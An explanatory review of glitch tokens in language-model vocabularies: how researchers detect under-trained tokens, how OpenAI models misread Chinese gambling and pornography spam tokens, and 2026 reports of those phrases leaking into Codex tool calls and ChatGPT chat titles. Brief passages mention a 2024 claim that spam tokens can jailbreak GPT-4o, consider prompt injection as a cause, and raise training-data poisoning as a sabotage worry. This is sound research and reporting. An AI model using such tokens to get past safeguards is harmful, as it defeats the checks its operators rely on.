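Land and Bartolo applied the procedure to 24 models and typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. They tested at most 2% of each vocabulary, so the real number is probably higher for some models. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, for example, they confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates, so there were probably many more just below the cut-off.

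The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on whether the tokenizer and the model learned from similar text. Pythia and OLMo v1.7 are about the same size and use nearly the same vocabulary, built from the Pile. Only 14 tokens failed in Pythia, which was also trained on the Pile, compared with 175 in OLMo, which was trained on different data. This supports the standard explanation of " SolidGoldMagikarp", that the tokenizer's training text differed from the model's.

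Many of the confirmed tokens are not English:

| Model | Confirmed / tested | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 462 / 2,540 | ーション, the Japanese counterpart of "-tion" in loanwords |
| Gemma 7B | 800 / 5,117 | हिंदीखरीदारी, "Hindi shopping" without the usual space |
| Command R | 306 / 5,012 | 目前尚未由人工引, roughly "has not yet been artificially intro-" |
| Rakuten 7B | 66 / 957 | 稲田大学, the name of Waseda University without its first character |

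(Rakuten 7B is a Japanese model that the company Rakuten built by extending the French company Mistral's model and its vocabulary.)

None of these examples advertises gambling or pornography. The Waseda token is a leftover like those BPE produces in every language. The Command R token breaks off in the middle of a word and probably comes from a stock sentence in Chinese descriptions of plants. Gemma's under-trained tokens also include several translations of "stock photos" and German words with ſ, an old form of the letter s. Boilerplate of any kind can produce such tokens, even if it isn't widespread. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming, published their tokenizer's training data, and Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens to a single file of solutions to a word game.

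Newer models have replaced most of those in the survey. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token of ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4. Each model failed at least one of three tasks (repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters) for between 11.9% and 19.5% of its vocabulary.

These counts use a broad definition of glitch tokens and don't measure how often any token appeared in training, so they don't mean that under-training has become more than ten times as common. Spelling and counting are hard for a model even with familiar tokens, because it receives each token as one unit and not as a series of letters. Between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the counting task.

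### Three later detectors

Other researchers have developed ways to search for glitch tokens directly. Testing a whole vocabulary takes hours or days, so each method predicts which tokens are worth testing.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes GlitchHunter, a program that finds glitch tokens using their tendency to have similar embeddings. It links each token to the 50 tokens with the nearest embeddings and divides the network into clusters. It then tests about 5% of the tokens in each cluster, discards the clusters that look normal, and repeats the process on the rest until nothing changes. In the team's own tests on eight models, GlitchHunter found 63% of the known glitch tokens on average, and over 99% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens. It took less than an hour and a half per model, compared with about six hours for a full test.

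GlitchHunter has done worse in other teams' comparisons. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that it found only 27% of the glitch tokens in the five models tested. (This is a different team from the one that labelled GPT-4o's Chinese tokens.) The team's own program has a model repeat a random 10% of its vocabulary and records the model's internal activity for each token, mainly in the later layers. It condenses each record to 75 numbers and uses them to train a classifier, which then sorts the remaining tokens into normal ones and suspected glitches.

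GlitchProber found 64% of the glitch tokens with no false alarms, in about an hour and a half per model instead of 27 hours. The 64% is more informative than the lack of false alarms, because the program retests every suspect with the same kind of request that defines a glitch token. The method's main contribution is to use the rest of the network's response to an embedding, which the embedding itself does not contain.

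The newest of the three is GlitchMiner, which looks for tokens that leave a model uncertain. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability that v comes next. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0. If two tokens each have probability 1/2, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

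Measuring the entropy of every token would take as long as testing them all, so GlitchMiner estimates it. From a starting token s, it calculates the gradient of the entropy, which indicates how the entropy would change if the embedding of s changed slightly. It then estimates the entropy for the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings:

H(t) ≈ H(s) + gradient · (embedding of t − embedding of s)

The estimate is accurate only for small differences, so the program considers only close neighbours. It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy, and starts again from there. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in response to three different prompts.

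Given 2,000 attempts on each of ten models, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's indicator and 83 for GlitchHunter. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B account for more than half of GlitchMiner's lead over Land and Bartolo's indicator, which found slightly more tokens on Qwen2.5. That indicator, a simple norm, is therefore still a good first filter, and GlitchMiner adds some tokens that it misses. But GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make a model uncertain, so it can miss tokens that the model misreads with complete confidence.

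These studies use the word "glitch" for very different sets of tokens. The counts below are for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Source | What counts as a failure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Probability under 1% in all three prompts (top 2% tested) | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Wrong token in all three prompts (2,000 tested) | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Failure in any of three tasks | about 2,300 |
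| GlitchProber | Failure in a single request to repeat the token | 6,425 |

(Land and Bartolo tested the basic model and the others its chat version. The figure of 2,300 follows from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and the share of the total that this represented.)

Most of the tokens in the longer lists are probably not rare. Li and colleagues searched three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, and the glitch tokens they had identified made up more than 2% of the text on average. Tokens that common must include ordinary punctuation and word fragments that appeared often in training but that a model still handles badly in some tasks. Of these four studies, only Land and Bartolo's compared its results with how often tokens actually appeared in the training data.

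### The spam tokens in gpt-oss

None of these teams examined the weights of a model that uses GPT-4o's vocabulary. OpenAI has published two such models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, calculated the norm of every token's embedding, apparently in the larger model. About 936 tokens have norms close to 2. They are reserved tokens, bytes that normal text does not contain, and one strange byte sequence. Land and Bartolo's account predicts this for tokens that never occurred in training.

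The Chinese spam tokens are not in this group, and many have high norms, around 200, not far below the 233 of the English word "The". For example, 北京赛车怎么, roughly "how to play Beijing racing", has a norm of 201. The Thai phrase for "today's football analysis" also has an unusually high norm.

By Land and Bartolo's first indicator, then, these tokens were trained, but a high norm does not guarantee that the model learned what they mean. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked several models to translate each one and name its language, four times per token. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, gpt-oss-120b answered correctly every time for 10 and never for 26. GPT-5 answered correctly every time for 18 and never for 19. Anthropic's Claude 4 was right every time, so the phrases do have meanings. However, Claude has a different tokenizer and may receive them in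 smaller, more familiar pieces.

A model can hardly translate a single token that was absent from its training data. Finke therefore concludes that OpenAI trained these models on phrases from adult websites, which is convincing for the tokens that the models recognised. Finke's inference that the unrecognised tokens were probably absent from the training data is harder to accept. The lottery phrase 彩娱乐彩票 has an embedding norm of 208, yet none of the five OpenAI models ever translated it correctly. If the token had never occurred in the training data, its embedding should be about as short as those of the reserved tokens, which went through the same training.

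More likely, such tokens did occur, but in text that revealed little about their meaning. Spam pages often list one slogan after another. A model trained on them can learn which slogans appear together without learning what any of them advertises. This would also explain why GPT-4o often answers one spam token with another.

The reason the norms are so high is less clear. Training algorithms commonly adjust the size of each update to the size of recent ones, so a rare token's embedding can change a lot each time the token appears. Finke did not test whether this explains the high norms. Readers of the post objected that many factors affect a norm and that the weight-decay explanation depends on training details that OpenAI may not have disclosed. Because of these objections, the norm can't be used to estimate how often a spam token occurred. The objections matter less for the simple comparison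 with the reserved tokens, since any unused token in the same model should look much like them.

Finke also looked for a possible source of the phrases. Tokens with more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tended to get more correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.448, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GitHub hosts some spam, as well as lists of phrases for content filters to block. But Finke acknowledges that phrases with many results there may simply be more common everywhere.

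The test covered only tokens with extreme norms, a small part of the 773 long Chinese tokens that the Tsinghua team classed as polluted. It also had no comparison group of ordinary Chinese phrases of similar length. The evidence suggests that the spam tokens Finke examined did appear in gpt-oss's training, but that the model learned the meaning of only some of them. It is unknown whether they appeared rarely enough to count as under-trained.

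GPT-4o's under-trained tokens could differ from those of the *gpt-oss* models. The number of such tokens can vary considerably between models with nearly the same vocabulary, as it does between Pythia and OLMo. The *gpt-oss* model card says those models were trained on text alone, with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights.

For closed models like GPT-4o, researchers can only send prompts and study the answers. Land and Bartolo asked models to reformat code with a list of passwords that contained suspicious tokens, without changing the passwords. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o altered many of them, and some of the models could not distinguish their wrong copies from the originals. In GPT-4o, they identified several problem tokens that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app.

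Even someone with full access to the weights cannot tell from a norm or a cosine distance whether people ever type the token, or whether the model will then ignore it, guess its meaning from the rest of the sentence or invent an answer.

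## Whether models can read and repeat these tokens

A model's weights give clues about its training, but the most direct way to test whether it can use a token is to prompt the model with it. Researchers have asked models to explain GPT-4o's spam tokens, repeat them and use them in sentences, and models with this vocabulary often fail at all three tasks. The cause of these failures is harder to determine, because some of the phrases would also puzzle many Chinese speakers.

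### Explaining and repeating spam phrases

Zhang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models two short requests in Chinese for each token, "Please explain" and "Please repeat", each followed by the token. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations. Its vocabulary lacks GPT-4o's spam tokens, so it receives the phrases in smaller pieces. A repetition counted as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

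| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo serves as the control. It uses OpenAI's previous vocabulary, which has no spam tokens, so it receives each phrase as a series of short, common tokens. It repeated every phrase correctly, while none of the nine models with the new vocabulary repeated more than 60.3% correctly. The tokens themselves are the likely cause of this gap. The obscurity of the phrases can't explain it, because repeating a phrase doesn't require understanding it.

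A model could also fail this test by refusing to repeat pornographic text. GPT-4 failed Li and colleagues' repetition test on an English slur because it declined to repeat the word. Refusals are unlikely to explain many of GPT-4o's failures, because Zhang's team describe its wrong answers as irrelevant text.

The obscurity of the phrases affects how well models explain them. GPT-4-turbo's score was 13.9 points lower on polluted tokens than on normal ones, although it received both kinds in small pieces. GPT-4o's score was 44.3 points lower. If the phrases were equally obscure to both models, obscurity would account for about 14 points of GPT-4o's drop and the tokens for the other 30. This split is rough because the two models also learned from different data.

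o4-mini explained slightly more of the polluted tokens than it could repeat, which seems the wrong way round. The judge may have been lenient. It is also possible that a model learns what a token is about, such as gambling, without learning which characters it contains. o4-mini works through a problem in writing before it answers, but this gave it little advantage over GPT-4o mini on these tokens. Any such reasoning starts from the same misread token.

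The newest models in this test date from April 2025, but the problem persisted after GPT-4.1. GPT-5 still failed on many such tokens in Lennart Finke's translation test.

### The same phrases as separate words

If the long tokens cause the errors, splitting them up should help. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 166 Chinese tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary, 20 of each length from two to nine characters and six longer ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each wrote a sentence with every token, first from the whole phrase and then from a list of the words in it. Human raters who did not know which model had written a sentence scored it from 0 (unrelated to the phrase) to 5 (correct and relevant).

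| Share of the 166 sentences | GPT-4, whole phrase | GPT-4, separate words | GPT-4o, whole phrase | GPT-4o, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the phrase or all its words | 80.7% | 91.0% | 45.2% | 83.7% |
| Scored 5 | 75.9% | 75.3% | 41.6% | 74.1% |
| Scored 0 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 34.9% | 0.6% |

One of the tokens means "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day". When GPT-4o was given the whole phrase, it wrote a sentence about learning new vocabulary. When it was asked what the phrase meant, it explained a different phrase, slang for faking transactions on WeChat. That answer is fluent and roughly on topic, so a user who doesn't know the phrase would have no reason to doubt it.

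The improvement from splitting is probably exaggerated, because a list of words makes the task easier. The model can use the words in any order without understanding the slogan. In the lottery example, GPT-4 turned the word for "every day" into a person called Tiantian, who follows lottery news on WeChat, and the sentence still scored 5. GPT-4's results with whole phrases are a better control, because its tokenizer cuts them into small pieces anyway. Of its sentences, 75.9% scored 5, compared with 41.6% of GPT-4o's, which agrees with the repetition test.

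Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o handled short tokens about as well as GPT-4, but its count of top-scoring sentences stopped growing once tokens had more than six characters. They attribute this to length, but longer tokens in this vocabulary are also much more likely to be spam, so we can't tell from this sample whether length or spam is responsible. A fair test would compare casino slogans with harmless tokens of the same length, such as "People's Republic of China".

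Asking GPT-4o to explain a token again does not help much. It explained each token five times, and GPT-4 judged the explanations accurate for 51.2% of the tokens and consistent for 68.7%. Some of this consistency comes from the temperature, which controls randomness. The researchers set it to zero, so the model should give nearly the same answer each time whether or not it is right.

GPT-4 also ranked the four sentences for each token by privacy and security. The sentence GPT-4o wrote from the whole phrase ranked first for 60.2% of the tokens, even though these sentences were the worst by every other measure. The team attributes this to GPT-4o's failure to notice that many of the phrases concern pornography and similar subjects. A model can therefore get a better safety score by misreading the request.

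The abstract of *Problematic Tokens* describes Chinese and Korean as under-resourced languages that suffer from this problem. But all 166 tokens are Chinese, so the experiment provides no evidence about Korean.

### Ordinary sentences cut in the wrong place

Tokenizers can also split harmless Chinese text in the wrong places. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a tokenizer may join characters that belong to different words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, collected sentences likely to cause this mistake.

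One test sentence, 日本公众号召抵制核废水, means "The Japanese public is calling for opposition to nuclear wastewater." It contains the words 公众 ("public") and 号召 ("call for"). But 公众号 is also a word, meaning an official account on WeChat, and a tokenizer that has a token for it may split the sentence there and leave 召 on its own. The researchers then ask the model who is calling for opposition. To create similar ambiguities in English, they had to delete spaces. For example, a tokenizer may split "movestable" into "move" and "stable" when the writer meant "moves table".

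On 44 handwritten Chinese sentences, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 61% of the questions and GPT-4 to 50%. The team also had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept 231 of those sentences. GPT-4o failed on 32% of the 231 and GPT-4 on 39%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that splitting sentences into the wrong tokens causes the wrong answers, but they never gave a model the same sentences split correctly. Their results suggest that the sentences are hard however a tokenizer splits them. GPT-4's vocabulary has few Chinese tokens, so it can contain few of the misleading words, yet GPT-4 answered half of the handwritten questions wrongly. Of two Qwen models with the same vocabulary, the small one failed on 80% of the larger set and the big one on 40%. The researchers found that both models had received the sentences only the big one got right with the same incorrect splits.

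These error rates are also a poor guide to error rates on normal Chinese. The team started with 8,000 random pairs of words and kept a sentence only if the misleading word was a token both in the sentence and in the answer from Qwen-7B, the small model. That left 894 sentences, from which they picked the final 231 by hand.

### Tokens that contain part of a character

A better way to test the effect of how text is split into tokens is to split the same text differently. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this for tokens that contain only part of a character.

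An English letter takes up one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese or Japanese character three. A tokenizer that works on bytes can therefore create a token that stops in the middle of a character. For example, the tokenizer splits the string サーミ能, an unlikely mixture of Japanese and Chinese, into two tokens, with the first two bytes of ミ at the end of one and the third byte at the start of the other. Neither token can be turned into readable text without the other. About 1% of the tokens in the five vocabularies that the team examined are incomplete like this, and they can only come from scripts whose characters take more than one byte.

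Many incomplete tokens are left over from merging bytes into characters step by step, and *Fishing for Magikarp* gives this as the likely reason they are often under-trained. To test the effect of incompleteness alone, Jang and colleagues ranked each vocabulary using Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the less-trained half. From the rest, they made as many as 100 pairs of incomplete tokens per model. Each pair joins characters from different scripts that are very unlikely to have appeared together in the model's training data.

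Each model received four prompts that should make it repeat the phrase, such as a direct request to repeat it and a question about its meaning. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four. The first comparison used pairs of complete tokens with a similar amount of training. The second used the original phrases, split at character boundaries.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same text, cut between characters |
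|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

For Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, this is strong evidence that a bad cut alone can make text unreadable to a model. The new cut should have made the task harder, because it gave the models more tokens to reproduce, in sequences that the tokenizer never creates and that they had therefore not met in training. The result is less clear for Exaone, a model from the South Korean company LG, which still failed on half of the phrases. Command R did slightly worse with the new cut. The team suggest that its vocabulary, about twice as large as the others', may have affected how well the model learned its tokens, but they have no firm explanation.

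The team call these failures hallucinations, although they measured only whether a model could copy the phrase. They occasionally saw a model confidently explain a term that probably doesn't exist, but they could not study this systematically because the phrases covered more languages than they could read. They note that models already invent meanings very often when asked about ordinary terms in low-resource languages. A made-up answer in such a language is therefore poor evidence of a faulty token.

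The researchers chose these phrases for being improbable, so few people would type them. The experiment does not test normal text, where an incomplete token usually appears next to the same tokens that complete it in the training data. Removing incomplete tokens from a vocabulary would make reading more reliable, but models could still write broken characters. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level vocabulary smaller than the full set of Unicode characters must either lack some characters or allow invalid byte sequences.

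### What counts as a glitch token

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, the test that has produced the largest counts of faulty tokens. It builds on the repetition, spelling and counting tasks that Li and colleagues used two years earlier, and a token counts as a glitch token if the model makes one mistake on any of them.

By this standard, Tang and colleagues, in *GlitchPatch*, found 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, or 11.86%. Land and Bartolo's method, which starts from the model's weights, typically confirms between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The extra tasks account for part of the difference, and Tang and colleagues recounted the tokens to show how much.

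| A token fails if the model gets this wrong | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 10,049 (7.8%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repetition, spelling or counting | 22,026 (17.2%) | 15,878 (12.4%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

Excluding the spelling and counting tasks lowers the totals by between a third and a half, but they remain far above the counts based on the weights. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 462 tokens in Llama 3 70B. With repetition alone, GlitchQuiz finds about 22 times as many in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same vocabulary.

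The rest of the gap is mostly because GlitchQuiz uses a stricter test. The model always outputs the most likely next token, and one wrong answer is enough to classify a token as a glitch token. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%, it answers wrongly and the correct token counts as a glitch token, even though its probability is far above Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold.

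Many of the tokens that fail such tests are ordinary words, and a model can make mistakes even with words that appeared millions of times in its training data. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama 2 13B repeated the German word "wurden" ("were") as "werden" ("become") and spelled "marzo", Italian and Spanish for "March", as "m-a-r-c-h-o". GPT-3.5 also misspelled an English word, writing "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y".

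Tokens with accented letters or non-Latin characters made up 37% to 46% of the glitch tokens in the four models that used Llama's tokenizer, but only 6% to 13% in the three OpenAI models. This doesn't show that Llama's tokenizer is worse for other languages, because the study does not report how many tokens with these characters each vocabulary contains. Nearly half of GPT-4's glitch tokens consisted only of punctuation or other symbols.

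People could dispute whether spelling and counting belong in the definition. *Tokenization Falling Short* treats poor awareness of length as a general weakness of current tokenization. If that is right, a wrong count is weak evidence of a problem with any particular token.

 Across thirteen tasks, *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) also found that even the leading models of the time struggled with variations in typing.

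*GlitchPatch* replies that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so a failure must have something to do with the token. But some tokens are longer and harder to count than others. The paper's figures for the two Llama models, which share a vocabulary, also suggest that general ability matters a lot. Compared with the 8B model, the 70B model has 43% fewer tokens that fail only at spelling or counting, but only 14% fewer that fail at repetition. Repetition therefore seems to be the better test of whether something is wrong with a token.

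Even so, models often fail more realistic tasks that contain the flagged tokens. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used each token in a question about a named thing, a sentence to copy and a piece of code to complete. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. The team did not report how often the models fail the same tasks with normal tokens, so some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

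A model that misreads a glitch token can apparently still understand the rest of the sentence. In another test, three models answered questions about the words next to a glitch token and were right 89.4% of the time. Replacing the glitch token with pieces that the models handle better left this figure almost unchanged, at 89.3%.

### How often these tokens occur in ordinary writing

The available figures are mostly for English. Tang and colleagues searched four standard sets of test questions and found a glitch token in 1.9% of the questions on average, ranging from 0.6% for school mathematics to 7.6% for programming. This average is low given that the tests for glitch tokens flag 12% to 20% of a vocabulary, so most flagged tokens must be rare in this kind of English text.

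Li and colleagues found a much higher rate in instructions and chatbot conversations, where these tokens made up over 2% of all tokens. At that rate, a 100-token question would contain at least two on average. The team do not break their figures down by language, so we cannot tell whether someone writing in Korean or Thai encounters such tokens more often than someone writing in English.

Zhang and colleagues counted 2.14% of the Chinese text in the mC4 web corpus as polluted, which is the closest figure for how common spam tokens are in Chinese. The share in people's own messages should be much lower, because mC4 includes the advertising itself. Some of the slogans are also unlikely to become single tokens when someone types them. For example, the token for "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day" begins with a space, and people writing Chinese rarely put a space before a phrase.

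Failures on normal tokens may matter more to these users. In the repetition test, GPT-4o failed on 4% of the normal Chinese tokens and o3-mini on 10.4%, while GPT-4-turbo made no mistakes. The test counts every token equally, but the models probably fail mostly on rarer ones, so the affected share of everyday Chinese text is probably smaller than these percentages.

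## Spam phrases reported in deployed products, 2024 to 2026

In the experiments described so far, models failed only after someone put a spam token in the prompt. In January 2026, users of OpenAI's products began to report that models were writing the phrases themselves, during work unrelated to China or gambling. The evidence consists of forum posts, pasted logs and a few articles. The logs are good evidence of what the faulty output looked like, but not of how often it occurred, because people post when something goes wrong and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many normal responses there were for each bad one.

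### The jailbreak claim of 2024

In May 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that users had found they could use GPT-4o's spam tokens to get completely unrelated answers from the model and, in rare cases, answers that OpenAI does not allow. Later tests confirmed that the tokens produce unrelated answers. The only evidence given for the disallowed answers is Zhengyang Geng's unpublished tests, and OpenAI did not respond to questions that MIT Technology Review sent before publication.

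Keeping a working jailbreak private is reasonable, but others then can't check how many attempts Geng needed or what else was in his prompts. It is also unclear whether the spam tokens in particular made the jailbreak work. To test this, he would have had to send the same request in plain Chinese, and again with equally strange tokens unrelated to advertising.

The reports from 2026 don't help with this question because none of them describes a harmful request that a model should have refused. The people who wrote them wanted code, an insurance update or an ordinary conversation. In one report, an OpenAI safety check flagged a response in a programming session, apparently because of the phrases OpenAI's own model had written.

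### Lottery slogans in tool calls

That session took place in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Codex runs commands and edits files by making tool calls, which are messages in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out.

Ryan_Rosztoczy1, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, reported Chinese gambling phrases in Codex's messages and in the code it wrote. Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, dates this first report to 27 January. The user noticed the problem only because a response was flagged, and then saw Codex undo changes to a file where it had written the characters. The pasted output, from an attempt to edit a file, repeats the editing tool's name a dozen times, with lottery slogans and the names of pornographic sites in between. It also contains the Thai for "free money", a Thai phrase about taking an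 oath and the Hindi word for "struggle".

Another user in the same thread, ruobin.chang, who mainly works in Japanese, posted a log from 20 February. GPT-5.3-Codex had written a plan for testing some software and asked, in Japanese, whether the plan was acceptable. The response should have ended there. It continued with a row of plus and hash signs, followed by this:

to=functions.exec_command մեկնաբանություն 天天中彩票不能json

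A command that prints today's date came next. The fragment closely follows the format of a tool call, although it looks like nonsense. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes harmony, a chat format in which control tokens that users are not meant to see separate the parts of a message. The table compares a harmony tool call with the log.

| Part of a tool call | What GPT-5.3-Codex wrote |
|---|---|
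| Name of the tool | to=functions.exec_command |
| Control token that introduces the channel | a space |
| Name of the channel, "commentary" | the Armenian word for "commentary" |
| Control token that introduces the data format | 天天中彩票不能, "win the lottery every day cannot" |
| Name of the format, "json" | json |
| Control token that introduces the data | a line break |
| The data | the command that prints the date |

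OpenAI has not published the format that GPT-5.3-Codex uses, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. The model chose a tool, named the data format and wrote a usable command, but it wrote ordinary text where the control tokens belong. The software therefore did not recognise a tool call and displayed it all as part of the answer.

The slogan breaks off after "cannot", so it is not a complete advertisement, but it resembles the long tokens that BPE assembles from pieces of repeated sentences. Other logs contain similar fragments, such as "win the lottery every day how", and also have a slogan directly before "json", as in the table. In the first user's log, the channel name is half translated, with the Telugu word for "commentary" followed directly by the English letters "ary".

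OpenAI's support staff asked ruobin.chang whether other models did the same. The user replied that Codex 5.2 had completed the same task without any Chinese, and that the phrases appeared only when the context (the text the model has to process) was long. According to the log, the faulty response followed 37,759 tokens of input, about 15% of the 258,400 that the model accepts, so the fault can occur when the context is far from full. The comparison with Codex 5.2 is weak evidence, because an intermittent fault can easily be absent from a single attempt.

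In February the problem also appeared in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that GPT-5.2-chat was supposed to call a tool but wrote the tool's name and a series of Chinese gambling brands, with some Thai. It then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server, and the developer had to pay for the output. ChatGPT treated the Chinese as gibberish when the developer asked it for a translation, while Google's Gemini translated it easily.

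The developer later removed two settings and could not reproduce the fault. One set the maximum number of tool calls to zero, and the other stopped the model from making several calls at once. The first setting might have blocked a tool call and forced the model to write something else. But the fault was intermittent, so a few clean runs are weak evidence that removing the settings fixed it.

A similar case involved a company that uses GPT-5.4 to update insurance records. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, one of its developers reports that the characters began appearing although the company had changed nothing. This company had also turned off simultaneous tool calls. The output included an insurer's name and a type of plan, apparently the data for the update, but the model never executed the tool. Another developer replied that the same fault was affecting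 clients and that a workaround was unstable.

Two of the Thai phrases in this log are informative because they are unrelated to gambling. One means "Secretariat of the Organization" and appears to be the same phrase that Yesilyurt found among the longest tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The other, "read the full text", also occurs in the log from GPT-5.2-chat. The two companies used different models for different tasks, so this phrase is much more likely to have come from a common source in OpenAI's vocabulary or training data than from the companies' own data.

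None of these users had written in Chinese, but Chinese spam tokens still caused failed tool calls, unwanted text in files, extra charges, and gambling slogans in products that other companies sell to their customers.

### OpenAI's response and the chat titles

Codex can also run tasks on a schedule. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes tasks that finished normally and then output what looked like internal scheduling data, followed by either "lottery every day" or 久久, a word common in the names of pornographic sites.

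Pinheiro, a physicist who writes about AI, links OpenAI's public acknowledgement to reports of this kind and dates it to 24 July. The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) gives 25 July in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article about why ChatGPT puts pornography and gambling advertisements in its titles. The time difference between the United States and China could explain the extra day. OpenAI's support staff wrote that they knew about the problem and expected future model updates to solve it.

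爱范儿's claim that OpenAI had done nothing for the previous half year except merge discussions and close new threads is a little unfair. In the thread that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 started, support staff had confirmed by February that they could see the Chinese characters, and they later asked for the IDs of affected requests, but they did not give a cause.

In mid-August, people who don't program began to see the phrases in the short titles that ChatGPT gives conversations. Some titles ended in gambling phrases or words from unrelated languages. For example, a title about the happiness of Sisyphus ended with 娱乐主管 ("entertainment manager"). By September, 爱范儿 found that such titles were clearly less common and that the phrases had almost disappeared from ChatGPT's answers. This is one editorial team's impression, and the team did not publish a count.

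The problem had not gone away completely. On 16 October, Pinheiro received a notification about a conversation on creativity that was entirely in Portuguese. Below the title were the characters 彩在线. The last two mean "online" and the first can mean "lottery" or "colour", so the phrase resembles the name of an online lottery but isn't clearly one. In late November, users were still discussing gambling phrases that appeared in chat titles.

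OpenAI may have improved the model that writes the titles. 爱范儿 suggests the simpler possibility that OpenAI checks the titles and regenerates bad ones, which would explain why a few still get through. It also reports that ChatGPT still gave irrelevant answers in October when asked to repeat or explain two spam phrases from GPT-4o's vocabulary. If so, at least one of ChatGPT's models probably still had these phrases as single tokens, and OpenAI had reduced the unwanted output without replacing the vocabulary.

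### Hacking, hidden advertising and broken text

Many users first suspected an attack. The developer who posted *Is ChatGPT hacked?* found no sign of unauthorised access to the company's account. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, contained no Chinese. The model had not searched the web either, so it could not have picked up instructions that an attacker had hidden in a search result, a common form of prompt injection.

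Codex reads files, so this check doesn't rule out injection in every case. But an attacker would have had to plant similar phrases in many unrelated projects, and would have gained very little. The posted logs contain brand names but no web addresses or contact details, and many of the slogans break off halfway.

One user in the Codex thread wondered whether OpenAI was testing covert advertising. This is very unlikely. The fragments promoted online lotteries, which another user pointed out are illegal in mainland China, and they reached people writing in English and Japanese who could not read them.

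Encoding errors don't explain the spam phrases, although one forum user recommended that the insurance company check how its code handled Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Such errors turn text into wrong characters, but they don't produce correctly spelled lottery brands, and certainly not the same ones at several companies.

Deliberate poisoning is harder to rule out. Pinheiro worries that someone could plant text in training data to sabotage AI systems, but acknowledges that the known incidents do not prove there was an attack or even a common cause. Ordinary search spam, which long predates the incidents, is enough to explain the phrases.

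By April, some Chinese developers had concluded that spam phrases were a sign of a genuine GPT model. 爱范儿 reported that a user on the forum LINUX DO asked whether a company reselling access to GPT had been hacked, because the model kept producing lottery advertisements. Other users jokingly congratulated the person on having the genuine model. Their reasoning is sound, because OpenAI's vocabulary has far more of these phrases than any other that researchers have checked.

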